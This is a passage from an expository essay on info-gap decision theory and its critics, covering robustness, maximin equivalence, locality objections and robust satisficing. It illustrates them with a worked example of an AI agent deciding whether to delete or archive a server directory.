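U(0.5) runs from 0.5 to 1.5, and U(3) runs from 0 to 4. In *Evidence and uncertainty*, Ben-Haim gives two axioms that any such family must satisfy. Under *contraction*, U(0) contains only the estimate. Under *nesting*, a set with a larger *h* contains every set with a smaller one. The sets carry no probabilities, so U(3) doesn't make 1.1 more likely than 3.9. There is also no largest *h*. The agent therefore doesn't know where in a set the true value lies or which sets are wide enough to include it.

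The lower limit of 0 is consistent with this, because it follows from the meaning of *u*, not from any knowledge of the server. *What is Info-Gap Theory?*, a page from the Technion, the Israeli university where Ben-Haim works, likewise allows limits on an unknown probability, which must lie between 0 and 1.

When there are several unknowns, analysts often use ellipsoids, which they can stretch if past data suggest that two quantities tend to rise together. They leave the size open but have to choose the shape, and the shape affects which action ranks highest.

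### Robustness and opportuneness

*Info-gap robustness* is the largest horizon of uncertainty at which an action still meets its requirement everywhere. If R(*a*, *u*) is the payoff of action *a*, then its robustness is

ĥ(*a*, *r*) = max { *h* : R(*a*, *u*) ≥ *r* for every *u* in U(*h*) }.

To calculate it, the agent looks at the least favourable *u* in each set. On the server this is 1 + *h*, since more dependence never helps. Deleting then pays 15 − 5(1 + *h*), or 10 − 5*h*, which is at least *r* as long as *h* is no more than (10 − *r*)/5. Archiving pays 8 − *h*, so its robustness is 8 − *r*. Asking has unlimited robustness if *r* is 5 or less, because no value of *u* changes its payoff, and no robustness if *r* is higher. (This use of the least favourable value is why critics call info-gap theory a version of maximin applied near a guess, a description that Ben-Haim rejects.)

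| Requirement | Delete | Archive | Ask | Most robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 3.0 | unlimited | Ask |
| 6 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0 | Archive |
| 7 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0 | Archive |
| 7.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Delete and archive tie |
| 8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | Delete |
| 9 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | Delete |

On a graph of robustness against the requirement, the lines for deleting and archiving cross at *r* = 7.5 and *h* = 0.5. An agent that needs a payoff above 7.5 should delete the directory, and one that needs only between 5 and 7.5 should archive it. Ben-Haim calls this switch a preference reversal.

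Counting the states in which each action met a standard produced the same pattern in the original table, so an operator using info-gap theory can still make an agent reckless by demanding too much. But info-gap theory gives a clearer warning. With a requirement of 9, deleting has a robustness of only 0.2, so the agent will miss the requirement if the true dependence is more than 20% above its estimate. The agent could report this and ask whether 7 would be enough. With that requirement, archiving would tolerate an error of 100%. In *Decision trade-offs under severe info-gap uncertainty*, Ben-Haim (2001) expects people to work this way, revising the requirement and the action in turn until they are satisfied with both.

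Someone also has to judge how much robustness is enough. In *Evidence and uncertainty*, Ben-Haim calls this "a delicate judgment" and suggests making *h* easier to interpret by expressing it without units, comparing the decision with similar ones, and considering how severe a failure would be. An agent on an unfamiliar server has few similar decisions to compare, so it would have to rely more on the severity of a failure. It could also require a larger *h* in less familiar surroundings.

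Robustness deals only with unwelcome errors, but an estimate can also be too pessimistic. *Opportuneness* is the smallest horizon of uncertainty at which a windfall becomes possible. For a windfall payoff *w*, it is

β̂(*a*, *w*) = min { *h* : R(*a*, *u*) ≥ *w* for some *u* in U(*h*) }.

The agent now looks at the most favourable *u* in each set. Suppose it hopes for a payoff of 12. Deleting reaches 12 if *u* is 0.6, so its opportuneness is 0.4. Archiving has a payoff of at most 9, even if nothing depends on the directory, and asking always has a payoff of 5. Since neither can reach 12, both have infinite opportuneness by convention. The scale can be confusing because a large number is good for robustness but bad for opportuneness.

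Ben-Haim's 2001 paper suggests that most decision-makers will concentrate on robustness and use opportuneness as a secondary tool, to choose between options that are otherwise close. This could be bad advice for a cautious agent, because neither function accounts for how badly an action fails once it has missed the requirement. At a requirement of 7.5, deleting and archiving have the same robustness, and opportuneness would break the tie in favour of deleting. But if the estimate is off by 3, deleting yields −5 and archiving yields 5.

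Ben-Haim has more recently proposed a different kind of opportuneness, for decision-makers who want to find out whether their estimate is wrong. A surprisingly poor result is informative, so he calculates the smallest *h* at which an action could produce one. He proves that robustness and this kind of opportuneness always conflict, because if one action is more robust than another at some payoff, it needs a larger error before its result can fall that low. An error of 1 can lower the payoff from deleting to 5, while archiving requires an error of 3. Deleting could therefore reveal a smaller error, but only after the files were gone. Ben-Haim suggests seeking such surprises in a test case. The agent might rename one unimportant subdirectory for an hour and see whether anything breaks.

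### The price of a guarantee

Ben-Haim draws two general lessons from robustness curves. The first, which he calls *zeroing*, is that a model's predicted payoff has no robustness. The agent predicts a payoff of 10 from deleting the directory. If it requires a payoff of at least 10, the robustness of deleting is 0, because even slightly more dependence than expected would bring the payoff below 10. Ben-Haim concludes that predicted outcomes are a poor basis for choosing between options when the models may be badly wrong.

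The second is a *trade-off* between robustness and performance. To tolerate a larger error, the agent must accept a lower guaranteed payoff. At a robustness of 1, deleting guarantees 5 and archiving guarantees 7. Each additional unit of robustness lowers the guaranteed payoff by 5 points for deleting but only 1 for archiving. Ben-Haim calls this loss the cost of robustness. The two lines cross because deleting starts from a better prediction but its guaranteed payoff falls faster.

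Both lessons apply to actions whose payoffs depend on the unknown. Asking is an exception because its predicted payoff of 5 has unlimited robustness, so there is no trade-off between payoff and robustness. Predictions still matter despite zeroing. For deleting and archiving, robustness is the predicted payoff minus the required payoff, divided by the points lost per unit of error. A higher predicted payoff therefore increases robustness at any requirement below it, but an action that is very sensitive to error may still be less robust than one with a lower predicted payoff.

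Robustness does not directly measure how likely an action is to succeed. However, Ben-Haim argues that the more robust option is often also the more likely to meet the requirement, and that people can therefore maximise an unknown probability of success by maximising robustness. This is always true in the server example. With a requirement of 6, deleting succeeds if *u* is at most 1.8, and archiving succeeds if *u* is at most 3. Archiving succeeds wherever deleting does, so it is at least as likely to succeed whatever the probabilities are. This depends on a larger *u* harming both actions. If the danger in archiving were a faulty disk, unrelated to *u*, the less robust action could easily be the more likely to succeed.

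### The innovation dilemma

People often have to choose between a promising option they know little about and a familiar one that seems worse. Ben-Haim calls this an *innovation dilemma*. An AI agent faces one when it finds an unfamiliar tool that seems to do in one command what its usual method does in ten. The tool might be much better, but it might also have effects the agent does not expect.

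The promising option does not have to be new. In a 2016 paper, Ben-Haim considers whether to polish a drilled hole in a metal plate. Stress builds up around the hole when the plate is under load, and engineers measure this with a stress concentration factor, which they want to keep low. An unpolished hole should be perfectly round, with a predicted factor of 2.0, but drilling can leave fine blemishes that raise the stress sharply. Polishing removes the blemishes but makes the hole slightly uneven, which gives a predicted factor of 2.9. The two options' robustness curves cross at a factor of about 3.3. An engineer who needs a lower factor should leave the hole unpolished, despite the risk of blemishes, and one who can accept a higher factor should polish it.

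A dispute over the light brown apple moth in California shows how such an analysis might inform public policy. Officials discovered the moth, a native of Australia, in the state in 2007. They feared heavy crop losses and trade bans, and started an eradication programme that included aerial spraying. Several entomologists at the University of California argued that the moth had been in the state for decades, did no damage to crops and could not be eradicated. A state court suspended the spraying in 2008, and officials later decided that eradication was no longer feasible.

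Ben-Haim, Osteen and Moffitt (2013), in *Policy Dilemma of Innovation*, analyse the choice with figures typical of the dispute, in billions of dollars:

| | Programme cost | Estimated loss | Unit of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Do nothing** | 0 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| **Intervene** | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Intervening has the lower estimated cost but a larger unit of error, because the programme might fail or cause harm, for example to people's health. The robustness of each policy is the largest acceptable loss minus the policy's estimated total cost, divided by its unit of error. The two policies are equally robust when the largest acceptable loss is about $1.4 billion. Intervening is more robust if the policymaker has to keep losses below this amount, and doing nothing is more robust if a larger loss is acceptable.

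The more robust option may still not be robust enough. If losses must stay below $1.1 billion, doing nothing has no robustness, while intervening can tolerate an error of about 0.84 units. Ben-Haim and colleagues point out that a policymaker might reasonably expect errors of "a few" units, in which case neither policy can be relied on to keep losses below that limit. With an error of three units, losses could reach $1.7 billion if the government does nothing and about $2.3 billion if it intervenes. A policymaker worried about errors of that size would therefore do nothing, even though the best estimate favours intervening.

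The analysis can also include any probabilities people have. Ben-Haim and colleagues consider a policymaker who gives 20% weight to the experts who think the moth is harmless, 40% to those who think intervention will work, and 40% to those who think it is useless. The curves for a two-period version of the problem still cross.

The result depends heavily on the units of error. Ben-Haim and colleagues would take these from historical data or expert judgement or, if neither were available, measure errors as a fraction of the estimated loss. This last method would raise the unit for doing nothing from 0.2 to 1.1. Intervening would then be more robust at every limit above its estimated loss, and the dilemma would disappear. The case for doing nothing therefore depends on judging that its consequences are relatively well known.

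An agent choosing between a familiar tool and a new one needs to make a similar judgement. If it assigns the same unit of error to both, the tool with the better prediction will always be at least as robust, so the analysis will never favour a familiar tool with a worse prediction. The agent has to recognise that it knows less about the new tool and increase that tool's unit of error accordingly. It can then use info-gap theory to work out the consequences, but the theory does not determine how large the increase should be.

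### How much contamination to remove

Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico applied the method to a problem based on a real contaminated site. A known amount of contaminant has spilled onto the ground above an aquifer that supplies a town with water. Regulations limit the contaminant's concentration at a point near the spill. Removing the contaminant is expensive and could expose workers to it or spread it further, so the laboratory has to decide how much to remove.

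In *Contaminant remediation decision analysis using information gap theory*, Harp and Vesselinov (2018) treat the rate at which the contaminant enters the aquifer as the main unknown. This rate depends partly on rain and melting snow, and past records may not include the most extreme events. Their estimate is a flow that declines steadily over the years. They consider sets of other possible flows and measure how much each deviates from the estimate over its whole history. A deviation of 39% could therefore mean a flow that is always 39% above the estimate, or one that mostly matches it but has a short and much larger surge.

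For each deviation, Harp and Vesselinov calculate the highest concentration that could result at the monitoring point. Robustness is the largest deviation at which this concentration stays within the legal limit. They calculate opportuneness using a stricter target, which the laboratory would like to meet but does not have to.

| Share of contaminant removed | Deviation at which compliance is still certain | Deviation needed for the stricter target to be possible |
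|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0 | 57% |
| 6% | less than 1% | 56% |
| 50% | up to about 39% | 39% |
| 76% | more than 39% | 0 |

The first row is a practical case of zeroing. According to the best estimate, removing about 4% of the contaminant is just enough to comply with the law. Somebody who trusted the estimate and wanted to save money would remove only that much, and would break the law if the flow turned out slightly worse. Removing half the contaminant allows for a substantial error in the estimate.

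Removing more of the contaminant improves both robustness and opportuneness. But on the server, an agent with a requirement of 6 gains robustness by archiving the directory instead of deleting it, and gives up a possible payoff of 12. The difficult question for the laboratory is how much to spend. Harp and Vesselinov suggest removing more than about 75% of the contaminant if the decision-makers want a relatively low risk, and consider removing less than 10% potentially unacceptable. They do not estimate the costs, but expect them to rise sharply as the share removed increases. They recommend plotting robustness against cost in a real application.

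The percentages also cover only errors in the flow of contaminant into the aquifer. Harp and Vesselinov assume that they know how fast the groundwater moves and how the contaminant spreads through it, although they acknowledge that information about both can be extremely limited. If the groundwater moves differently than they assume, the laboratory could exceed the legal limit even if the flow of contaminant matches the estimate exactly.

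## Whether info-gap is a worst-case rule applied near a guess

Moshe Sniedovich, an operations researcher in Melbourne, has campaigned against info-gap theory since 2006. In *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory*, Sniedovich (2010) argues that info-gap robustness is a simple case of maximin and therefore not new. He also argues that it examines only the neighbourhood of the estimate and therefore cannot deal with deep uncertainty. Neither criticism proves the other, because whether a rule is new does not determine how far from the estimate it looks.

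### Choosing a horizon against nature

Under maximin, the agent picks an action and nature picks the worst state for it. Info-gap robustness fits this pattern if the agent also picks a horizon. Suppose the agent is considering action *a* and names a horizon *h*. Nature then picks any *u* in U(*h*), and the agent's score is

g(*h*, *u*) = *h* if R(*a*, *u*) ≥ *r*, and 0 otherwise.

If U(*h*) contains even one value at which the action misses its requirement, nature picks that value and the agent scores 0. The agent scores *h* only if the action meets the requirement everywhere in U(*h*). Its best possible score is therefore the largest horizon at which the action always succeeds, which is the definition of info-gap robustness:

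ĥ(*a*, *r*) = max over *h* of [ min over *u* in U(*h*) of g(*h*, *u*) ].

On the server, with a requirement of 6, the agent's scores after nature's choice are:

| Horizon named | Delete | Archive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

The best scores are 0.8 for deleting and 2 for archiving, the same robustness values as before. An agent that picks the action and the horizon together will archive the directory.

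Engineers call this number the *radius of stability*, the distance from a nominal point to the nearest point at which a system fails. If the nominal point is the estimate and failing means missing the requirement, this distance is info-gap robustness. Sniedovich (2022), in *Review 2-2022*, collects uses of the term going back to 1957, when an astronomer applied it to the distance beyond which external forces sweep stars away. In 1962 two numerical analysts used it for the largest circle inside which a formula stays stable. By the 1980s the term also described how far one could strain an engineering or economic system before it began to break down.

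Ben-Haim accepts that his theory is related to worst-case methods but insists that it is different. In a passage from his 2010 book, quoted in Sniedovich's *The Mobile Radius of Stability Theorem*, he denies that his strategy is "the amelioration of purportedly worst cases". Ben-Haim (2008), in *Info-Gap Economics*, argues that an analyst who wants to limit the damage in the worst case has to know how large the model's error could be, and often has no idea. An info-gap analyst calculates only how large an error the decision can tolerate, not how large the error really is. *Info-gap management of public health Policy for TB with HIV-prevalence* similarly defends the theory by arguing that people who can barely describe a typical scenario usually cannot describe the worst one.

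This is a good reply to somebody who applies maximin to the original payoffs. On the server, *u* has no upper limit, so neither deleting nor archiving has a worst payoff, and maximin cannot rank them, but info-gap theory can. However, Sniedovich's version of maximin doesn't need a worst payoff either. It depends only on whether each set U(*h*) contains a failure, and its scores are never below 0. The reply therefore doesn't refute the equivalence. Some users of info-gap theory have accepted something close to it. Wintle and colleagues, in a 2011 paper quoted in Sniedovich's *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011), wrote that info-gap "generalizes the maximin strategy" by finding the worst outcome at larger and larger horizons.

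Ben-Haim also points out that the user of info-gap theory supplies a requirement, while the user of a worst-case method supplies a bound on the error. As a result, they can choose different actions. Suppose the agent knows that its estimate of *u* is off by at most 2. The worst payoffs are then 0 for deleting, 6 for archiving and 5 for asking, so a worst-case rule favours archiving. But if the agent requires a payoff of 8, info-gap theory favours deleting, which has a robustness of 0.4, while archiving and asking have none. Ben-Haim acknowledges that the info-gap choice may turn out worse when the error is large, but he thinks it is right for somebody who needs to meet the requirement.

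The different inputs matter in practice because an operator may know what result is needed without knowing how wrong the agent could be. However, this difference doesn't show that info-gap theory follows a different logic. In the example, one method receives a requirement and the other an unrelated bound, so it is not surprising that their results differ.

### Matching the requirement to the horizon

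Troffaes and Gosling (2011), in *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds*, worked out when the two methods agree. They accept that Sniedovich's maximin model is "fully equivalent" to an info-gap model, but his proof replaces the original payoffs with a score of *h* or 0, while their own theorem keeps them.

They compare info-gap theory with *Γ-minimax* (gamma-minimax), which extends maximin from states to probability distributions. The decision-maker considers a set of distributions, finds each action's highest expected loss over that set, and picks the action with the lowest such loss. If the set contains every distribution confined to U(*h*), the highest expected loss is the worst loss in U(*h*), and Γ-minimax becomes ordinary maximin within that horizon.

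Let L\*(*h*) be the lowest worst-case expected loss that any action can guarantee at horizon *h*. The theorem has two conditions:

- The decision-maker's limit on losses is exactly L\*(*h*).
- L\* starts to rise immediately beyond *h*.

Under these conditions, the most robust actions are exactly the Γ-minimax actions at *h*. L\* rises beyond *h*, so no action can stay within the limit there, and none has a robustness above *h*. The actions that reach *h* are those that guarantee a loss of at most L\*(*h*), which are the Γ-minimax actions by definition.

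The server example uses payoffs instead of losses, but the argument is the same. For each horizon, the agent can find the highest payoff that any action guarantees and use that as its requirement.

| Horizon | Best guaranteed payoff | Maximin within the horizon | Info-gap with that payoff as the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9 | Delete | Delete |
| 1 | 7 | Archive | Archive |
| 2 | 6 | Archive | Archive |
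| 3 | 5 | Archive and ask tie | Ask |

In the first three rows, someone who saw only the agent's choices could not tell which rule it was using. The last row breaks the second condition, because asking guarantees 5 at every horizon, so the best guarantee stops falling. At a horizon of 3, maximin ranks archiving and asking equally, while info-gap theory ranks asking higher because its guarantee still holds at larger horizons. Troffaes and Gosling think any reasonable person would agree with info-gap theory in a case like this.

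Γ-minimax can be the better rule when losses jump. Suppose the worst-case loss of one action jumps from 1 to 4 just beyond an uncertainty horizon of 1, while that of another jumps from 2 to 5. If the limit on loss is 3, both actions have a robustness of 1, so info-gap theory cannot choose between them. Γ-minimax selects the first action, because its worst-case loss is lower at every horizon. The two methods can therefore differ, but only in unusual cases if the loss limit matches the horizon.

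Troffaes and Gosling's main example concerns a herd of 250 imported animals, some of which may carry a dangerous disease. Customs officials must decide how many to test, and the cost of testing rises roughly with the square of that number. They destroy the herd if any animal tests positive, which costs 100,000 units, but letting a diseased animal through costs 10 million. The main unknown is the probability that any one animal is infected. The info-gap analysis assumes only that this probability is very small, so its sets of possible values run from 0 to *h*.

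| Highest acceptable expected loss | Animals to test | Highest infection probability tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 2 | 0.021% |
| 1 million | 4 | 0.043% |
| 2 million | 6 | 0.091% |
| 3 million | 10 | 0.148% |
| 4 million | 13 | 0.216% |

A more conventional analysis, which gives the infection probability a distribution with an average of 0.16%, also recommends testing 10 animals, with an expected loss of about 3 million. Troffaes and Gosling are not surprised that the two methods agree, because they gave both similarly pessimistic inputs.

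They also look for *maximal* actions, those for which no alternative has a lower expected loss under every distribution in the set. At a horizon of 0.148%, testing any number of animals from 1 to 10 is maximal, and info-gap theory recommends the top of that range. A second theorem explains why this recommendation is maximal. If L\* rises all the way from 0 to *h*, then every action that info-gap theory recommends for some limit in the corresponding range is maximal at *h*. By varying the limit, an analyst can therefore find at least some of the maximal actions, and all of them in the herd example.

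This gives info-gap choices some protection against a basic mistake. Under the theorem's conditions, no alternative does better than the recommended action for every probability distribution within the horizon. But no distribution within a horizon of 0.148% allows an infection probability of 1%. The theorem doesn't show how an action would do if the estimate were badly wrong, which is the subject of Sniedovich's other charge.

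### What lies beyond the nearest failure

Suppose an agent has to choose a setting for a program that will run overnight. The server's load could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, and the agent's estimate is 10%. A tuned setting works only if the load is between 5% and 15%. A general setting works at every load except between 12% and 13%, where a bug makes it fail.

| | Distance from the estimate to the nearest failure | Share of the range in which it works |
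|---|---|---|
| **Tuned** | 5 | 10% |
| **General** | 2 | 99% |

Info-gap theory favours the tuned setting because its nearest failure is farther from the best guess. But an RDM analyst who tested both settings in 200 futures, spaced evenly across the whole range, would see the tuned setting fail about 180 times and the general setting two or three times.

Sniedovich (2012), in *Fooled by Local Robustness*, says that a radius of stability is the wrong tool when the estimate is poor, the range of possibilities is vast and nobody can say which possibilities are more likely. Engineers normally use it to study small disturbances around a value they have reason to trust. In *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory*, Sniedovich says that the theory itself allows the estimate to be a wild guess or even a rumour, and he calls it "voodoo" to expect a robust decision from such an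 input.

Ben-Haim replied in 2007 that an info-gap analysis is not local because its sets expand, usually without limit. Sniedovich's *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* quotes and rejects this reply. The sets can expand forever, but the calculation for each action stops at its first failure. Sniedovich calls the unexamined region beyond that point a "No Man's Land". If the load could never exceed 20%, the tuned setting would still have a robustness of 5, even though it would work in half the possible range instead of a tenth. Sniedovich is right, and his answer also shows a drawback of Ben-Haim's claim that the analyst does not need to know the worst case. The analyst can do without a bound because nothing beyond the first failure affects the result.

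The tuned setting can still be a reasonable choice. It fails if the load is outside 5–15%, and the general setting fails if the load is between 12% and 13%, so the tuned setting is more likely to work when the first condition is less likely than the second. If the agent's errors followed a bell curve, this would be true as long as their standard deviation was below about 3 percentage points. An agent might well be that accurate after watching this server for a year, but it would have no grounds for thinking so ten minutes after arriving.

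Looking at the whole range also requires a judgement, because counting evenly spaced futures gives a load of 90% the same weight as one of 11%, as Laplace's rule does. An agent that distrusts its estimate could at least repeat the info-gap calculation from other estimates. From an estimate of 50%, the tuned setting has no robustness because it already fails there, while the general setting has a robustness of 37. If the preferred action changes this easily with the estimate, the agent knows that it is relying heavily on its guess.

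The objection is much weaker when there is only one unknown and higher values are always worse. In the server example, once deleting or archiving fails at some value of *u*, it fails at every higher value, so finding the first failure is enough to know where each action fails. The agent's estimate hardly matters either, since with a requirement of 6, archiving is more robust than deleting whether the estimate is 0.5, 1 or 1.5. But this simplicity comes from replacing the three original states with a single number. In the original table, a calculation that stopped at the monthly job would have missed archiving's better result in the next column.

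### Why closeness to the estimate should count

Ranking actions by the distance to their nearest failure makes sense if small errors are more plausible than large ones. Info-gap theory is supposed to make no such assumption. Hayes, Barry and colleagues identify this as a serious inconsistency in *Severe uncertainty and info-gap decision theory* (2013), an assessment published in an ecology journal. In passages quoted in Sniedovich's *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making* (2013), they object that users bring in plausibility "in an ad hoc manner", which contradicts the theory's core premise. They want anyone who applies the theory to explain why it should give useful answers in that case, not just claim that it handles severe uncertainty.

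This is the most damaging version of the locality objection because it leaves defenders of the theory with an awkward choice. If they say the truth is probably near the estimate, they should defend that claim, and they may be able to use it in a probabilistic method. If they say they have no idea where the truth is, they need another reason to care more about a failure at a distance of 2 than about failures everywhere beyond a distance of 5. One possible reason is that an agent must promise to cope with errors up to a certain size, but that reason comes from the agent's task, not from the theory.

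The philosopher Jan Sprenger takes a more favourable view. In a 2011 conference paper, also quoted in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, he praises info-gap theory for letting people start from their best scientific model without averaging over many. But he notes that a single estimate may be badly biased, that the result depends on how analysts measure distance from it, and that analysts often examine neither choice. He also doubts that the method suits systems such as the climate, where acceptable and unacceptable outcomes may not form tidy regions. The two settings for the overnight program are a small example of this problem.

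In an earlier abstract, Sprenger nevertheless argued that local methods are often the only ones available, because a complete analysis would require probabilities that are pure guesswork. Sprenger later argued in *Environmental Risk Analysis* that precaution also concerns how scientists build, evaluate and use their models, not only the rule for making the final decision. For an AI agent, this would mean spending at least as much effort on checking the estimate as on calculating the robustness of each action.

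Replacing info-gap theory with a probabilistic method does not entirely avoid this difficulty. McCarthy, in *Contending with uncertainty in conservation management decisions*, points out that a probability distribution is also a model, and that choosing one restricts the kinds of uncertainty an analyst can consider. The same is true of a list of possible models, which rarely includes a perfect one. A distribution does, however, specify how much weight the far-off possibilities receive.

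### When greater robustness means a better chance of success

Ben-Haim's strongest reply is that the more robust action is often more likely to succeed. He supports this with two *proxy theorems*, in which robustness stands in for the unknown probability of success.

The simpler theorem covers cases like the server, with one unknown number. The outcome must move in a single direction as this number rises, and the sets around the estimate must be intervals that are the same for every action. The requirement must set a minimum or a maximum, but not both. Under these conditions, if one action is more robust than another, it is at least as likely to succeed.

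A more robust action can be less likely to succeed than a less robust one if the two are vulnerable to errors in opposite directions. Suppose the estimate is 10, one action succeeds whenever *u* is at most 15, and another succeeds whenever *u* is at least 7. Their robustness values are 5 and 3. But if *u* is probably around 50, the first action will probably fail and the second will probably succeed. When both actions are vulnerable to errors in the same direction, as deleting and archiving are, the less robust action cannot be the more likely one to succeed.

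The other theorem allows many unknowns as long as the outcome is a linear function of them. Suppose the decision-maker wants to keep a loss below a limit. Each action has a predicted loss and a unit of error, and the worst loss at horizon *h* is the predicted loss plus *h* times the unit of error. Robustness is then the limit minus the predicted loss, divided by the unit of error, as it was for the apple moth.

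The actual error, measured in the same way, is (actual loss − predicted loss) / unit of error. An action succeeds exactly when this *standardised* error is no larger than the action's robustness. If standardised errors have the same probability distribution for every action, then an action with greater robustness is at least as likely to succeed, even if that distribution is unknown.

But someone has to choose units of error that make the distributions the same, and that takes real knowledge. In the moth dispute, a change of units made intervening more robust even at limits where doing nothing had been more robust, and the theorem cannot support both rankings. Ben-Haim acknowledges that the theorem depends critically on the distributions being the same, and says that decision-makers may have to learn the right units. This is less than learning all the probabilities, but it is still a lot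 to ask of an agent in unfamiliar surroundings, which would need to know how its errors about a new tool compare with its errors about an old one.

Neither theorem generally covers two-sided requirements, such as keeping a quantity between two limits. An action that moves the expected outcome away from one limit moves it towards the other. The overall robustness depends only on the nearer limit, while the probability of success depends on both. Ben-Haim therefore recommends deciding which kind of error matters more and using a one-sided requirement. That would not help with the choice between the two overnight settings, because the tuned setting fails on both sides of the estimate, and the general setting fails and then works again as the load rises.

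The theorems thus answer the locality objection mainly in cases where it was already weak. They give no reason to expect the more robust action to be more likely to succeed when an action can fail near the guess and succeed farther from it.

### Limiting the shortfall at every distance

Info-gap robustness records where an action first misses its requirement but not what happens afterwards. Long, Sim and Zhou (2021), in *Robust Satisficing*, propose a model that keeps the requirement and takes account of every distance from the estimate. An action may fall short of its target when the estimate is wrong, but the shortfall has to stay in proportion to the error. They write the condition for costs. For payoffs, with an estimate *ũ* and a target *r*, it becomes

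R(*a*, *u*) ≥ *r* − *k* × |*u* − *ũ*| for every possible *u*.

The smallest *k* that satisfies this condition is the action's *fragility*, and the decision-maker chooses the action with the lowest fragility. An action that always meets its target has a fragility of 0. If an action misses its target even when the estimate is correct, its fragility is infinite because no value of *k* is large enough.

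On the server, suppose the agent sets a target of 8. The table shows what happens as the true dependence rises above the estimate.

| Error | Delete: payoff | Delete: shortfall per unit of error | Archive: payoff | Archive: shortfall per unit of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 8 | 0 | 7.6 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | −5 | 4.3 | 5 | 1 |
| 10 | −40 | 4.8 | −2 | 1 |

The shortfall per unit of error approaches 5 for deleting and is always 1 for archiving, so their fragilities are 5 and 1. Asking is infeasible because it yields only 5 even if the estimate is right. The agent therefore archives the directory. Under info-gap theory with the same requirement, it would have deleted the directory.

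This fixes a worrying feature of info-gap theory, which is that a demanding requirement pushes the agent towards a gamble. It also makes the choice depend on the range of possible errors. If the agent knew that its error could not exceed 0.4, deleting would always meet the target, so its fragility would be 0. Archiving has the lower fragility only if errors above 0.5 are possible.

Whether the new ranking is better depends on what the target means. Any unfavourable error, however small, leaves archiving slightly short of 8, which is acceptable if 7.6 is nearly as good as 8. But if the target is a legal limit on pollution, a small violation may be almost as serious as a large one, and the distance to the first violation is again the more useful number.

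Under this model, the agent still prefers to avoid nearby failures. Suppose each overnight setting scores 1 if it works and 0 if it fails, and the target is 1. The tuned setting first falls short at a distance of 5 and the general setting at a distance of 2, so their fragilities are 1/5 and 1/2. The agent still chooses the tuned setting, because when every failure is equally bad, fragility is 1 divided by the info-gap robustness. The ranking can change only if the tuned setting does more damage at high loads. For example, if it fell short by 100 at full load, its fragility would be at least 100/90, or about 1.1, and the agent would choose the general setting.

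Long and colleagues designed their model mainly for people who have some data. The estimate is then a probability distribution based on past observations, and the distance measures how far the true distribution is from it. They usually use the *Wasserstein distance*, which is the smallest average distance one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. The expected cost under any other distribution may exceed the target by at most *k* times that distribution's distance from the estimate.

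They compare robust satisficing with robust optimisation, a common method that finds the best worst-case outcome within a set of fixed size and ignores everything outside it. In one of their examples, a planner can stock several locations in advance at a cost of 1 per unit, or pay 2 per unit for emergency deliveries later. The planner assumes a limit on total demand. If this limit is low enough, the best choice under robust optimisation is to stock nothing, because wherever the planner puts the stock, the worst case is that all the demand appears somewhere else. The planner then pays the emergency price for everything. Under robust satisficing, the planner instead spends some of the acceptable cost on stock spread across the locations.

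Long and colleagues can also bound the probability that the true expected cost exceeds the target by more than a given amount, provided there are enough independent observations and not too many extreme values. They admit that this bound depends on constants that are hard to estimate. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) replaces these constants with a check against data. It sets aside some past cases, measures how the chosen policy would have done on them, and uses the results to bound the probability of missing the target. An agent with a log of similar servers could do the same, but it would have no suitable cases to set aside for a server unlike any in its log.

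## Whether "good enough in most scenarios" is a rational standard

Robust satisficing is the rule of choosing an action that is good enough under many assumptions. It sounds sensible, but so do several rules that recommend other actions. Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether a rational person facing deep uncertainty should follow the rule in the form RDM's developers recommend. Those developers have said that only experience can show whether RDM leads to better decisions. Nobody can yet have that experience with plans whose effects take a century to appear, so Mogensen and Thorstad think the case for the rule has to rest on argument.

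### The trouble with a single best guess

John Broome, a philosopher who writes about climate ethics, defends the orthodox alternative. He accepts that the climate evidence does not fix precise probabilities, but he would choose some anyway, as a best estimate, and maximise expected value. His advice is to "do your best with probabilities and values". Mogensen and Thorstad object that the best action under this estimate may be poor, or even disastrous, under other distributions that the evidence allows.

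In the server example, again ignoring the monthly job, suppose the evidence allows any chance from 1% to 5% that the files are the only copy of some records. If the agent assumes 1%, it deletes the directory. Compared with archiving, it gains 0.92 if the chance is 1% but loses 3.4 if it is 5%.

A Bayesian has a good answer to this example. An agent that finds 1% and 5% equally credible should act on their average, 3%, which favours archiving by 7.94 to 6.7. Broome does not tell anyone to pick one figure from the range and ignore the others. Expected utility also counts the loss of 100 in full. In a well-known argument for using a single probability at all, Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose choices satisfy certain axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility under one probability distribution.

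The theorem does not determine which distribution to use. The economist Charles Manski, in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), points out that Savage constructs probabilities from a pattern of choices, and that they need not correspond to anything in the world. Savage's axioms therefore give the agent a reason to be consistent, but no reason to use 3% instead of 1.5%, and at 1.5% it should delete. Mogensen and Thorstad doubt that an agent with so little evidence should let its choice depend on which probability it uses.

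### Rules that depend on the extremes

The agent could keep the whole set of distributions. Philosophers compare such a set to a committee in which each member has one precise opinion. The agent then needs a rule for turning the committee's opinions into an action, and Mogensen and Thorstad criticize the familiar rules.

Under the *Liberal* rule, the agent may take any action that is best according to at least one member. It may delete the directory, because deleting is best according to the members that put the chance of records below about 1.9%. In the tax and subsidy study, this rule would probably permit every policy. The *Conservative* rule permits only an action that is best according to every member, and no action in the server case meets that condition.

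Other rules rank actions by their lowest expected payoff over the set, or by a weighted average of the lowest and the highest, as Hurwicz did with states. Mogensen and Thorstad object that these rankings depend only on one or two extreme members of the set. They imagine two tax policies with similar results if markets work as standard economics assumes, and similarly poor results if markets fail badly. If markets fail moderately, only the first policy does well. These rules give that advantage no weight, so they would favour the second policy if it did slightly better at the extremes.

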